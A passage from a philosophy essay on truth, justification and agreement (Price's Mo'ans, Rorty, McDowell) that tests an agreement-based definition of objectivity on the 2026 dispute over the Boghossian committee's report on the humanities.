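Atkin, in *Intellectual hope as convenient friction*, follows several recent interpreters who read Peirce as describing an assumption or hope that guides inquiry. People who take up a question have to hope that it has an answer they would reach if they kept inquiring. On this reading, the sand is no longer a counterexample, because a hope can be disappointed. But then Peirce has explained why it makes sense to keep looking when everyone nearby already agrees, without saying what makes a claim about the sand true or false.

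### Speakers with nothing to correct

Rorty denied that truth is a goal beyond justification because he thought philosophers should ignore any distinction that doesn't affect what people do.

The philosopher Huw Price accepted Rorty's test and argued that truth passes it. He first presented his paper "Truth as Convenient Friction" in 1999, with Rorty present, and published it in 2003. The paper distinguishes three norms of assertion. A speaker who breaks any of them gives others some reason to object.

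1. Sincerity: don't assert what you don't believe.
2. Justification: don't assert what you lack good grounds for, by your own lights.
3. Truth: don't assert what isn't so.

Suppose again that the air is at 16 degrees and the dial is stuck at 19. Anna thinks it's 16 but says it's 19, which breaks the norm of sincerity. Ben believes it's 19 and says so, but he hasn't checked, so he breaks the norm of justification. Cara reads the dial, which has always worked before, and says it's 19. She is sincere and has good grounds, but she is wrong. Only the third norm, truth, gives anyone a reason to correct her.

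To find out what the third norm does, Price imagines people who have only the first two. He calls them the Mo'ans, because they make "merely opinionated assertions". They criticise one another only for lying and for saying things without grounds.

Suppose Cara and Dina are Mo'ans. Cara says that it's 19, and Dina, whose thermometer reads 16, says that it's 16. A Mo'an can go wrong only by saying something she doesn't believe or by lacking good grounds for it. Cara and Dina each believe what they say and have good grounds, so neither has anything to correct in the other. It is as if Cara had said "My own opinion is that it's 19" and Dina had said "Mine is that it's 16". Both reports can be correct. Price compares this to the way people in ordinary life present a view as their own opinion when they want to state it without starting an argument.

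Among ordinary speakers, Dina would think Cara was mistaken before knowing her reasons. Each would feel some pressure to persuade the other or to reconsider, and one of them might check the dial. Price thinks that truth adds this pressure: "Truth is the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another." The friction is convenient because it gets people to share evidence they would otherwise keep to themselves.

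The norm of justification can't do the same job by itself. Cara gets new evidence when she hears about Dina's thermometer, and she no longer has good grounds if she ignores it. But Dina's reading counts against Cara's only if Cara already thinks that the air has one temperature and that they can't both be right. If Cara took Dina to be reporting an opinion, like a preference, there would be nothing to reconcile. A Mo'an who privately thought that the air has one temperature could still learn from Dina, but Dina would have no complaint against one who didn't think so.

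People can also suspend the third norm. If one person thinks strawberry ice cream is the best and another prefers chocolate, they usually don't think that either has made a mistake. Price calls this a no-fault disagreement. People treat it as an exception, which he takes as evidence that the norm normally applies.

This gives the agreement definition a way to distinguish "the air is at 19 degrees" from "the room is cold", which counting acceptances can't do when all five people in the room accept both. Price would ask how they'd treat someone who disagreed. They would tell a newcomer who said the air was at 30 degrees to look again, but they'd probably accept that someone who had just been running felt warm. The test isn't perfect, because some people also treat taste in wine or music as a matter of getting it right.

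Price doesn't think the norm requires a theory of what truth consists in. He is a deflationist, meaning he thinks truth isn't a substantial property such as correspondence, but he believes other deflationists have overlooked what the word does. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) agrees with Price that speakers need the concept, but holds that they use it to accept or reject one another's authority rather than to express approval or disapproval.

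### Rorty's replies

Rorty first replied that people treat a disagreement as somebody's fault only when it affects what they have to do together. They argue about whether to send weapons to a country at war because they need a decision, but they don't argue about ice cream unless, as he put it, the manufacturers decide to make only one flavour. Price answered that philosophers argue about many things nobody will ever act on, and that people also disagree about whether a question matters for cooperation.

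Knowles thinks this reply of Rorty's is better than Price allows. People often end an argument by saying "Whatever", and a pragmatist who wants to change how people argue might tell them to say it more often. But whether a dispute is worth continuing is a different question from whether anyone is mistaken. Cara and Dina might drop the subject of the temperature because lunch is ready, each still sure that the other is wrong. If the manufacturers decided to make only one flavour, customers would have to argue about which, but nobody would need to conclude that people who prefer chocolate have a false belief about strawberry.

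Rorty then changed his approach and denied that there could be any Mo'ans. He argued that people can't learn to justify a claim by their own standards unless they know what it is to justify it to others. Creatures who never tried to correct one another wouldn't be making assertions. At most, a few people might talk like Mo'ans within a society where others argued in the normal way.

In *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, Price (2026) recalls that this reply seemed to count in his favour. He had set out to prove that the third norm makes a difference to behaviour, and if removing it would leave nothing we could recognise as assertion, the difference could hardly be larger. He adds that imagining the Mo'ans is still useful, as an invented history can explain what a concept is for. The comparison comes from Bernard Williams and Edward Craig, who used imaginary stories about early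 human needs to explain why people value truthfulness (Williams) and why they have a concept of knowledge (Craig).

Price's answer works only if what the Mo'ans lack is truth. David Macarthur and Michael Bacon, whom Knowles discusses, think they lack only justification to other people, which Rorty already accepted. Price had pointed out that someone can challenge the whole community's standards of justification. If every engineer uses the same formula, an engineer who says the formula is wrong isn't justified by their standards, but may well be right. Macarthur replies that Rorty never thought those standards were fixed, and that people come under pressure to change their views when they meet better information, arguments and methods. Bacon quotes Rorty's remark that many intellectual revolutions began with "people making unwarranted assertions".

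This is a good account of how communities change their minds, but it depends on the word "better", which has the same problem as before. Knowles also points out that neither Macarthur nor Bacon deals with the ice cream example. Friends can discuss flavours at length and explain themselves to one another without anyone being at fault. So the social side of justification can't be what distinguishes the two kinds of disagreement.

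Price's account also has a gap, because it explains the truth norm by its effect on people who disagree. When all five people read the same stuck dial, they are all wrong, but they don't disagree, so there is no friction. Price's norm still applies, since it forbids saying what isn't so, but his explanation of why people need the norm doesn't cover this case.

Price quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of two animals that have learned to respond in the same way to the same things. One of them bolts, as they both do when a predator is near, and the other stays where it is. If no predator appears, there is room for the idea that the first animal made a mistake. Davidson didn't think this could be turned into a definition of error. Price suggests that early speakers made use of the idea of a mistake by starting to praise those who agreed with them and blame those who didn't. But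 if both animals had bolted when there was no predator, they would have agreed and both would have been wrong.

Knowles reaches a similar conclusion differently. He builds on Paul Showler's objection, which asks whether people would go on correcting one another if they learned that the practice was only a useful habit. Price had answered that they could no more stop caring about truth than about food or sex. Knowles isn't convinced, and thinks the only safe answer is that the habit helps people find out about their surroundings. Price wouldn't welcome that answer, because he wanted one account of all talk, and it would separate talk whose correctness depends on the world from talk whose correctness doesn't. Someone who only wants to keep the agreement definition has no reason to avoid this division, and needs it to separate the thermometer reading from the cold.

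### Answering to the world

Rorty had technical objections to the idea that we must answer to the world, but he also disliked it because he saw it as a leftover from religion. In his view, people had once thought they owed obedience to God, and then to Reality, with scientists or philosophers in the place of priests. He hoped they would grow out of this and recognise no authority except one another.

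John McDowell replied to Rorty in a 2000 essay, "Towards Rehabilitating Objectivity". He agreed with much of Rorty's story. Some philosophers had pictured the world as hidden behind people's ideas of it, so that only a special theory could put anyone in touch with it, and McDowell was as keen as Rorty to give up this picture. But he thought Rorty was wrong to blame the idea that a belief is correct or incorrect depending on how things are. That idea is much older and more ordinary than the picture of a hidden world, and people can keep it without the picture.

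McDowell's main argument is that two norms apply to anyone who makes a claim. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will carry a twenty-tonne lorry. She has spoken correctly by the first norm if her colleagues accept what she says, and by the second if the bridge will carry the lorry. To state the second norm, she needs only the disquotational use of "true", which Rorty himself accepted. She doesn't need to compare her belief with the bridge from outside all her beliefs, because she states the norm in the same words she uses to talk about bridges.

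McDowell also argues that the first norm makes sense only because of the second. When the engineer shows her colleagues a load test, she offers it as a reason to think the bridge will hold. They would misunderstand her if they took it as a way of winning their approval. If nobody cared whether bridges held, it would be hard to say why a load test was a better argument than anything else that might win their approval.

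It is also unclear why the second norm would be humiliating. Priests and kings can give orders and punish people who disobey, but nobody has to take orders from a bridge, and no official has the job of speaking for it. The engineers choose what to build, what to measure, in which units, and how much risk to accept, but they can't make the bridge stronger by agreeing that it is. If we are worried about authority, we have more reason to worry about the audience, since it can fire an engineer who disagrees.

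Geras (1995), in *Language, Truth and Justice*, makes the political version of this point. If truth belongs wholly to particular discourses or social practices, he argues, the victims of an injustice lose their last and often best weapon, saying what really happened. They can only tell their story alongside the one told by the people who wronged them. Suppose a whole country agrees that its police shot nobody at a demonstration. A mother whose son died there needs to be able to say that everyone is wrong. Telling her that a more imaginative audience might accept her claim would not help. Rorty could answer that witnesses and photographs will persuade people and the word "true" won't. He would probably be right, but the photographs matter to her because they show what the police did.

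Rorty gave up part of his position in the same year as McDowell's essay, in response to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg. Ramberg, drawing on Davidson, argued that people can recognise one another as speakers only by treating one another as able to be right or wrong about things. According to Rydenfelt (2026), in *Remnants of Representationalism*, Rorty then said that he had been wrong to go from criticising theories of accurate representation to denying that true statements "get things right". He now accepted that "most of what you talk about you get right", and he considered this the true part of realism.

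The concession was limited. Knowles notes that Rorty thought people get particular things right, such as snow, tables and foreign policies, but still saw no sense in getting "reality in itself" right. Rorty also still denied that the search for truth is distinct from the search for happiness. He said that talk of Zeus and talk of positrons bring out different patterns in the world, neither more real than the other, and that only their usefulness for human happiness distinguishes them. Rydenfelt objects that this separates choosing a vocabulary from choosing a theory more sharply than anyone can. Quine, for instance, thought that people posited both gods and physical objects to make sense of experience, but he still called it a scientific error to believe in Homer's gods. Voparil (2026) adds that the view Rorty took from Davidson leaves his own ethical and epistemic commitments unexplained.

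Even the limited concession is enough for the sentence about the continents. If true statements get things right, then the geologists can all agree about the continents and get the continents wrong. (Knowles doubts that Rorty needed to concede so much, and thinks that his comments on Price mostly come from his earlier and more austere position. This may be why he and Price never quite settled the matter.)

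### Keeping truth separate

So the agreement definition can stand if truth remains a separate concept, and it also needs that concept. Suppose each of the five people accepts the thermometer reading and wants no argument for it, but wrongly thinks the other four have doubts. The reading is settled, but the claim "the reading is settled" isn't, because none of them believes it. If "true" meant "settled", it wouldn't be true that the reading is settled, even though all five accept it. To apply the definition, we have to be able to say how many people accept a claim, whatever they think the number is.

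An audience also needs something to aim at. If it aimed only at settling questions, it could reach its goal by picking an answer and forgetting about the alternatives. Olsson's *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth* describes Rorty's debate with the French philosopher Pascal Engel, about what use truth has beyond justification, as ending in a standoff. It uses a general theory of rational goal-setting to question whether truth is really unsuitable as a goal. It does seem possible to aim at something without knowing for certain when one has reached it. A doctor can aim to cure a patient of cancer, although no test can prove that every cancerous cell has gone. That aim gives the doctor a reason to order another scan even after everyone on the ward has stopped worrying.

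A drawback of keeping truth separate is that the definition gives no reason to trust the audience's judgement. If the council tells a visiting driver that it is objective, for the engineers on the register, that the bridge can carry a twenty-tonne lorry, the driver still needs a reason to think that these engineers would have noticed if it couldn't.

This also means users of the definition can't dismiss a dissenter for misusing words. An engineer who says, "I know it's settled, but it isn't true," is making a claim about the bridge, and her colleagues can't answer it by pointing to how many people agree. They have to ask what she has found, and perhaps test the bridge again.

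## Applying the definition to a dispute over humanities scholarship

In June 2026 a committee of ten scholars complained, as the engineer did, that members of whole academic disciplines were treating unsettled questions as settled. This dispute prompted the essay comparing "objective" with "flat". Both sides have argued about what objectivity is and who should judge it, so it is a good case for trying out the agreement definition. Applying the definition doesn't require taking a side on the politics.

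### How the committee worked

Chancellors Daniel Diermeier of Vanderbilt and Andrew Martin of Washington University in St. Louis asked for the inquiry in August 2025. They worried about falling support for the humanities and about complaints that scholars let ideology distort their work. They gave the task to Paul Boghossian, who wrote *Fear of Knowledge*, and he chose the other nine members: three more philosophers, two historians, and one scholar each from anthropology, sociology, linguistics, and literature.

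Subgroups studied philosophy, anthropology, sociology, history, literary studies and music studies, often with help from outside experts. The whole committee then reviewed their findings. All ten members signed the resulting *Report on the State of Scholarship in the Humanities* (Boghossian, Appiah and colleagues, 2026).

They rejected the harshest version of the complaint and found serious scholarship in every field, but they also saw some signs in every field that political criteria were replacing scholarly ones. In philosophy, they thought the trouble was largely confined to one subfield. Two of the members later wrote a report on philosophy that calls the field "generally healthy", according to Weinberg (2026) in *The Vanderbilt Report's Sub-Report on Philosophy*. They were most critical of anthropology, where they saw a widespread decline in standards, a pervasive rejection of objectivity,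 and routine punishment of reasonable dissent.

Boghossian and colleagues called their conclusions provisional and said that their examples illustrate the problems but do not show how common they are. They admitted that most of their claims about the extent of the problems lack the quantitative evidence a peer-reviewed study would need. They also told administrators that the report justified at most a closer study of particular departments.

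### What the committee meant by objectivity

The committee wrote that it needed only a "minimal distinction" between accounts that are politically attractive and accounts that are true or well supported, and it didn't offer a theory of objectivity. It gave the example of an heir to a tobacco fortune, who has a motive for not believing that smoking causes cancer, although that motive isn't evidence about whether it does.

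This is a different idea from agreement, and the committee has a good counterexample to the agreement definition. In the ancient world, augurs followed elaborate rules for reading the future from the behaviour of birds. Boghossian and colleagues call such rules "bogus". People widely accepted these rules, but the predictions had no support. If all the augurs in a college accepted that the birds' behaviour foretold a victory, that claim was objective for them under the agreement definition.

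The committee also uses "settled" differently from the agreement definition. It accepts that every discipline closes some questions. A physics journal, for example, rightly refuses to review plans for a perpetual-motion machine. A discipline can even close a question reasonably and be wrong, just as a jury can follow the proper standard of proof and convict an innocent person. The committee objects when scholars treat a politically charged question as settled although it isn't. That objection makes sense if "settled" means that the evidence justifies closing the question. Under the agreement definition it's close to a contradiction, because only the audience's attitude settles a claim.

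The charge that anthropologists have repudiated objectivity is just as hard to restate in terms of agreement. It would have to mean that they no longer settle questions together, but the committee complains of nearly the opposite, that they have settled too many and are too hard on anyone who disagrees.

### The evidence about anthropology

Part of the evidence comes from statements by anthropologists. Akhil Gupta, then president of the American Anthropological Association, said in a 2021 address that the discipline's "political project" was to challenge the "commonsense of capitalist consumerism". In 2023, Fernando Villanea wrote in the journal *American Anthropologist* that all truth is subjective and that the discipline should instead serve people it has harmed. In 2025, José Santos wrote in the same journal that all ethnographies, which are close studies of how a group of people live,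 aim at advocacy.

The committee also quotes the anthropologist Charles Hale, who wrote in 2008 that people always make knowledge claims in a political context. This is weaker evidence, because it is about researchers, not facts. Boghossian later granted in *On the Subordination of Scholarship to Politics* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2026) that Hale's claim is true in a "boring sense". Villanea's remark is plainly about truth, so it fits the charge much better.

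The committee also cites the AAA's decision in 2023 to cancel a panel on the relevance of biological sex to anthropology, partly to protect the "dignity and safety" of people attending. It then cites a letter in which three anthropologists defended the decision, arguing that a biological binary ignores the evidence and conflicts with the empirical basis of their field. The committee thinks the panel's question was open, and presumably the people who wanted to hold the panel did too.

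In the second episode, a paper from the same year reported that women hunt in 79 per cent of foraging societies. Most scholars had thought that men do almost all the hunting. Fifteen specialists reanalysed the paper's data and found serious errors in its methods. The committee's internal report on anthropology attributes the paper's publication to its political appeal and to the fact that all its authors were women.

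The errors are good evidence against the paper, but that explanation is a guess about other people's motives. The paper also appeared in *PLoS ONE*, a general science journal, so it isn't obvious what its publication shows about anthropology. Specialists published a correction within about a year, as one would hope in a healthy field.

The committee's verdict on anthropology uses the words "widespread", "pervasive" and "routinely", which are claims about how common the problems are. A few statements and episodes can show that something happens, but the committee itself said its examples don't establish how often. Its anthropologist, Joseph Henrich, wrote a longer supporting chapter, so the committee had more to rely on than the published quotations. Even so, the wording is stronger than the committee's own reservations justify.

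### The replies

In a statement quoted by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), the AAA rejected the verdict "on evidentiary and methodological grounds". The council's president, Joy Connolly, regretted that the committee hadn't consulted the professional societies of the fields it criticised most. She also called a headline in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, "Has the Left Ruined the Humanities?", misleading. The introduction to Hale's *A Response to the Report on Scholarship in the Humanities* (2026) adds that a reporter had reached some of the scholars cited as bad examples, and nobody had told any of them that they had been cited.

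Kottak, in *A Hit Job with Footnotes*, makes the most useful objection about the evidence. Biological anthropologists study skeletons and population genetics, archaeologists reconstruct past behaviour from material remains, and linguistic anthropologists analyse the structure of languages. Kottak, who has done fieldwork in Brazil and Madagascar for more than sixty years, adds that many cultural anthropologists also do systematic empirical work. We learn very little about any of them from a sentence by Villanea. The committee could answer that the country's main anthropology journal published the sentence, and that a president of the association said something similar. Those facts are a fair reason to worry about what the discipline's leaders think its purpose is, but they don't show that an archaeologist's dates are wrong.

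Philosophers mostly criticized the committee's idea of scholarship. 3:16 AM's *My Initial Response to the 'Report on the State of Scholarship'* found the minimal distinction almost impossible to disagree with, but asked "Minimal according to whom?" Philosophers still dispute what truth, evidence and objectivity are. On this critic's reading, the committee starts with a modest principle that nearly everyone accepts, then uses it to judge whole traditions whose members mostly accept it too. Feminist philosophers, for instance, rarely deny that there are facts. They ask whose testimony people have ignored, and the answer may help to establish more facts.

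The same critic accuses the committee of quoting selectively, and in one case it's easy to see why. Boghossian and colleagues introduce a passage from the legal scholar Khiara Bridges by saying that she endorses a radical view of truth. When Boghossian quoted the passage again a few weeks later, he wrote that Bridges was explaining the view "though not explicitly endorsing" it.

The philosopher Jason Stanley argued that what people know can depend on what is at stake for them. Suppose someone remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday a few months ago. That may be enough for them to know it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but not if a friend would miss a rent payment because the bank was closed. Stanley calls this pragmatic encroachment, and thinks it implies that political considerations can affect how much evidence a scholar needs.

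Boghossian replies that higher stakes raise the standard of evidence without favouring either answer. He complains that scholars accept some claims on thin evidence because the claims seem to protect vulnerable people, which lowers the standard when the stakes are high. He is right about the simplest version of Stanley's view. But when one mistake would be much worse than the opposite one, the standard may reasonably be higher for the answer that risks the worse mistake. A doctor needs less evidence to order a second scan than to send a patient home. This justifies caution about the riskier answer, but it doesn't justify announcing that the safer one is true. Stanley responded that his view has many versions, some of which make evidence itself depend partly on interests, and that no single principle separates good work in the humanities from bad.

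### Four audiences

To apply the agreement definition, we need an exact claim. The committee's verdict is roughly that "scholarly standards in American anthropology have declined widely". The table also includes a version of the minimal distinction for comparison. The threshold is again 0.9. Nobody has surveyed these audiences on either claim, so all entries outside the committee's row are estimates.

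| Audience | "Standards in American anthropology have declined widely" | "An account can be politically attractive and badly supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropologists | Not objective | Probably objective |
| All scholars | Not objective | Probably objective |
| The committee | Objective, if its members consider the matter closed | Objective |
| The public | Not objective | Probably objective |

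Not all anthropologists reject the verdict. Henrich accepts it, and Law & Liberty's *A Steel Spine Lies Hidden Beneath Too Many Feathers* (2026), by another anthropologist, finds the committee too mild. But the AAA rejects it, and its magazine has published an issue of thirteen articles titled *Anthropology Defended* (Mallin, 2026). It would be very surprising if nine in ten anthropologists accepted the verdict.

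Suppose instead that a survey found that 95 in 100 anthropologists were confident that their standards are sound and that the question needs no more discussion. The claim that the standards are sound would then be objective for the discipline. If a historian went through a hundred articles and found that most ignore contrary evidence, the claim would remain objective unless the finding changed anthropologists' minds. Similarly, a sceptic in the ancient world could have recorded every failed prediction without making augury any less objective for the augurs.

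Outsiders could still try to show that the view is less settled than its supporters think. If anthropologists hide their doubts because they fear for their careers, a confidential survey might find that only 70 in 100 really agree. But no survey of current members would detect the process that Boghossian and colleagues describe, in which people who disagree may leave a discipline or never join it, so that those who remain agree sincerely. The more thorough the selection, the closer the share gets to 1. Part of the dispute is whether anything like this has happened in anthropology, and we can't tell from the share alone.

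If the audience is the committee, all ten members accept the verdict. The AAA's view doesn't change that, because the AAA isn't a member. The only obstacle to calling the verdict objective is that the members called their conclusions provisional, so they may think it needs further defence. They could remove that obstacle by deciding that their conclusions are final, without reading another article.

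The ten signatures also aren't ten independent judgements. In *Report Reflections, Part 1*, Rubin describes leading the research on sociology, and Henrich assessed anthropology. To the extent that the other nine relied on Henrich's chapter, their signatures add little to Henrich's opinion. That opinion deserves weight, since Henrich has worked in and around the discipline since 1993. But Henrich recalls finding it "sinking into a quagmire of epistemological conflict" on arrival, so the committee would have benefited from an anthropologist who began with a better impression.

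Widening the audience to all scholars brings in chemists and economists who have never read an ethnography. Most would have no opinion about the standards of ethnography, just as most of the public had none about the Higgs boson. The public has even less basis for an opinion. If enough people saw the *Chronicle*'s headline and believed the answer was yes, the claim that the humanities are ruined could become objective for them even if none of them had read an anthropology journal.

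### Who should review a discipline

The committee also had to choose an audience. Its members think that administrators should normally defer to the experts in a field. But if a whole field has gone wrong, as if astronomy had turned into astrology, they think administrators should listen to minority voices inside the field and to neighbouring disciplines "with better standards". This is sensible, but nobody can find out which standards are better by counting who accepts them, because astrologers may agree with one another as much as astronomers do.

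Boghossian and colleagues also recommend outside reviewers "who take the problems seriously". This is harmless if it means people who will look carefully, but if it means people who already believe the problems exist, it selects the audience by its opinion, like the councillor who wanted to ask only the daily users of the bridge. Connolly's proposal has a similar weakness. Professional societies know their fields and should probably have had a chance to comment, but their officers have an obvious interest in the answer. A fair review would need some people whom each side trusts.

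### Appeals to agreement and appeals to evidence

Both sides use both kinds of argument. The committee appeals to agreement when it says that mainstream philosophers reject relativism. It also argues that relativists can't apply their view to itself, and readers can assess that argument without knowing how many philosophers accept it. The reanalysis of the hunting data is an appeal to evidence. The committee stresses that its fifteen authors are leading experts, but anyone willing to work through the data could look for the same errors.

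Stanley appealed to other people's opinions when he mentioned that his book on the subject had won a major prize. He did so to show that philosophers haven't settled the question against him, and philosophers' opinions are the right evidence for that. The prize would be a poor argument for the book's conclusions. Similarly, the 3:16 AM critic's references to decades of debate about objectivity show that a question is open among specialists, but not which answer is right.

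One of the committee's examples shows how signatures can be used in place of an argument. In 2017 the philosopher Rebecca Tuvel argued in *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy, that the case for accepting people's gender identities also applies to racial identities. 800 people signed an open letter complaining, among other things, that she had not engaged enough with work by the people most affected. Readers could check that complaint by looking at her citations. The number of signatures gave the editors a reason to expect trouble but had no bearing on whether her argument worked.

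Some of the replies criticize the committee's members rather than its claims. According to Leiter Reports' *A weak response to the “Boghossian Report” by the AAUP chapters* (2026), professors' associations at the two universities complained that the members had not acknowledged their own public biases. If the members were biased, readers have a reason to check their evidence more carefully, though the evidence may still be good. The committee's guess about why a journal published the hunting paper is open to the same criticism. Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus are more useful than either, because they help readers examine why each group agrees.

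### What the two sides already share

The dispute becomes much smaller when we look for claims that both audiences accept, as with Bellarmine and Galileo. The committee says that there is serious scholarship in every field, and its critics agree. The 3:16 AM critic accepts that the quotations are genuine and that some scholarship is openly activist, and sees nothing wrong with the minimal distinction itself. These claims are good candidates for being objective for both sides, and the definition is useful for finding them.

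The remaining disagreement is mostly about how common bad scholarship is, and no choice of audience will settle that. Someone could draw 300 articles at random from the main anthropology journals, remove the authors' names, and ask raters chosen by both sides whether each article supports its conclusions and deals with contrary evidence. Since the committee says that standards have declined, the raters would also need a sample from, say, 1990. They might find that openly political articles are rare, or common but no worse supported than the rest. The hardest part would be for the two sides to write down, before any rating, what counts as good support.
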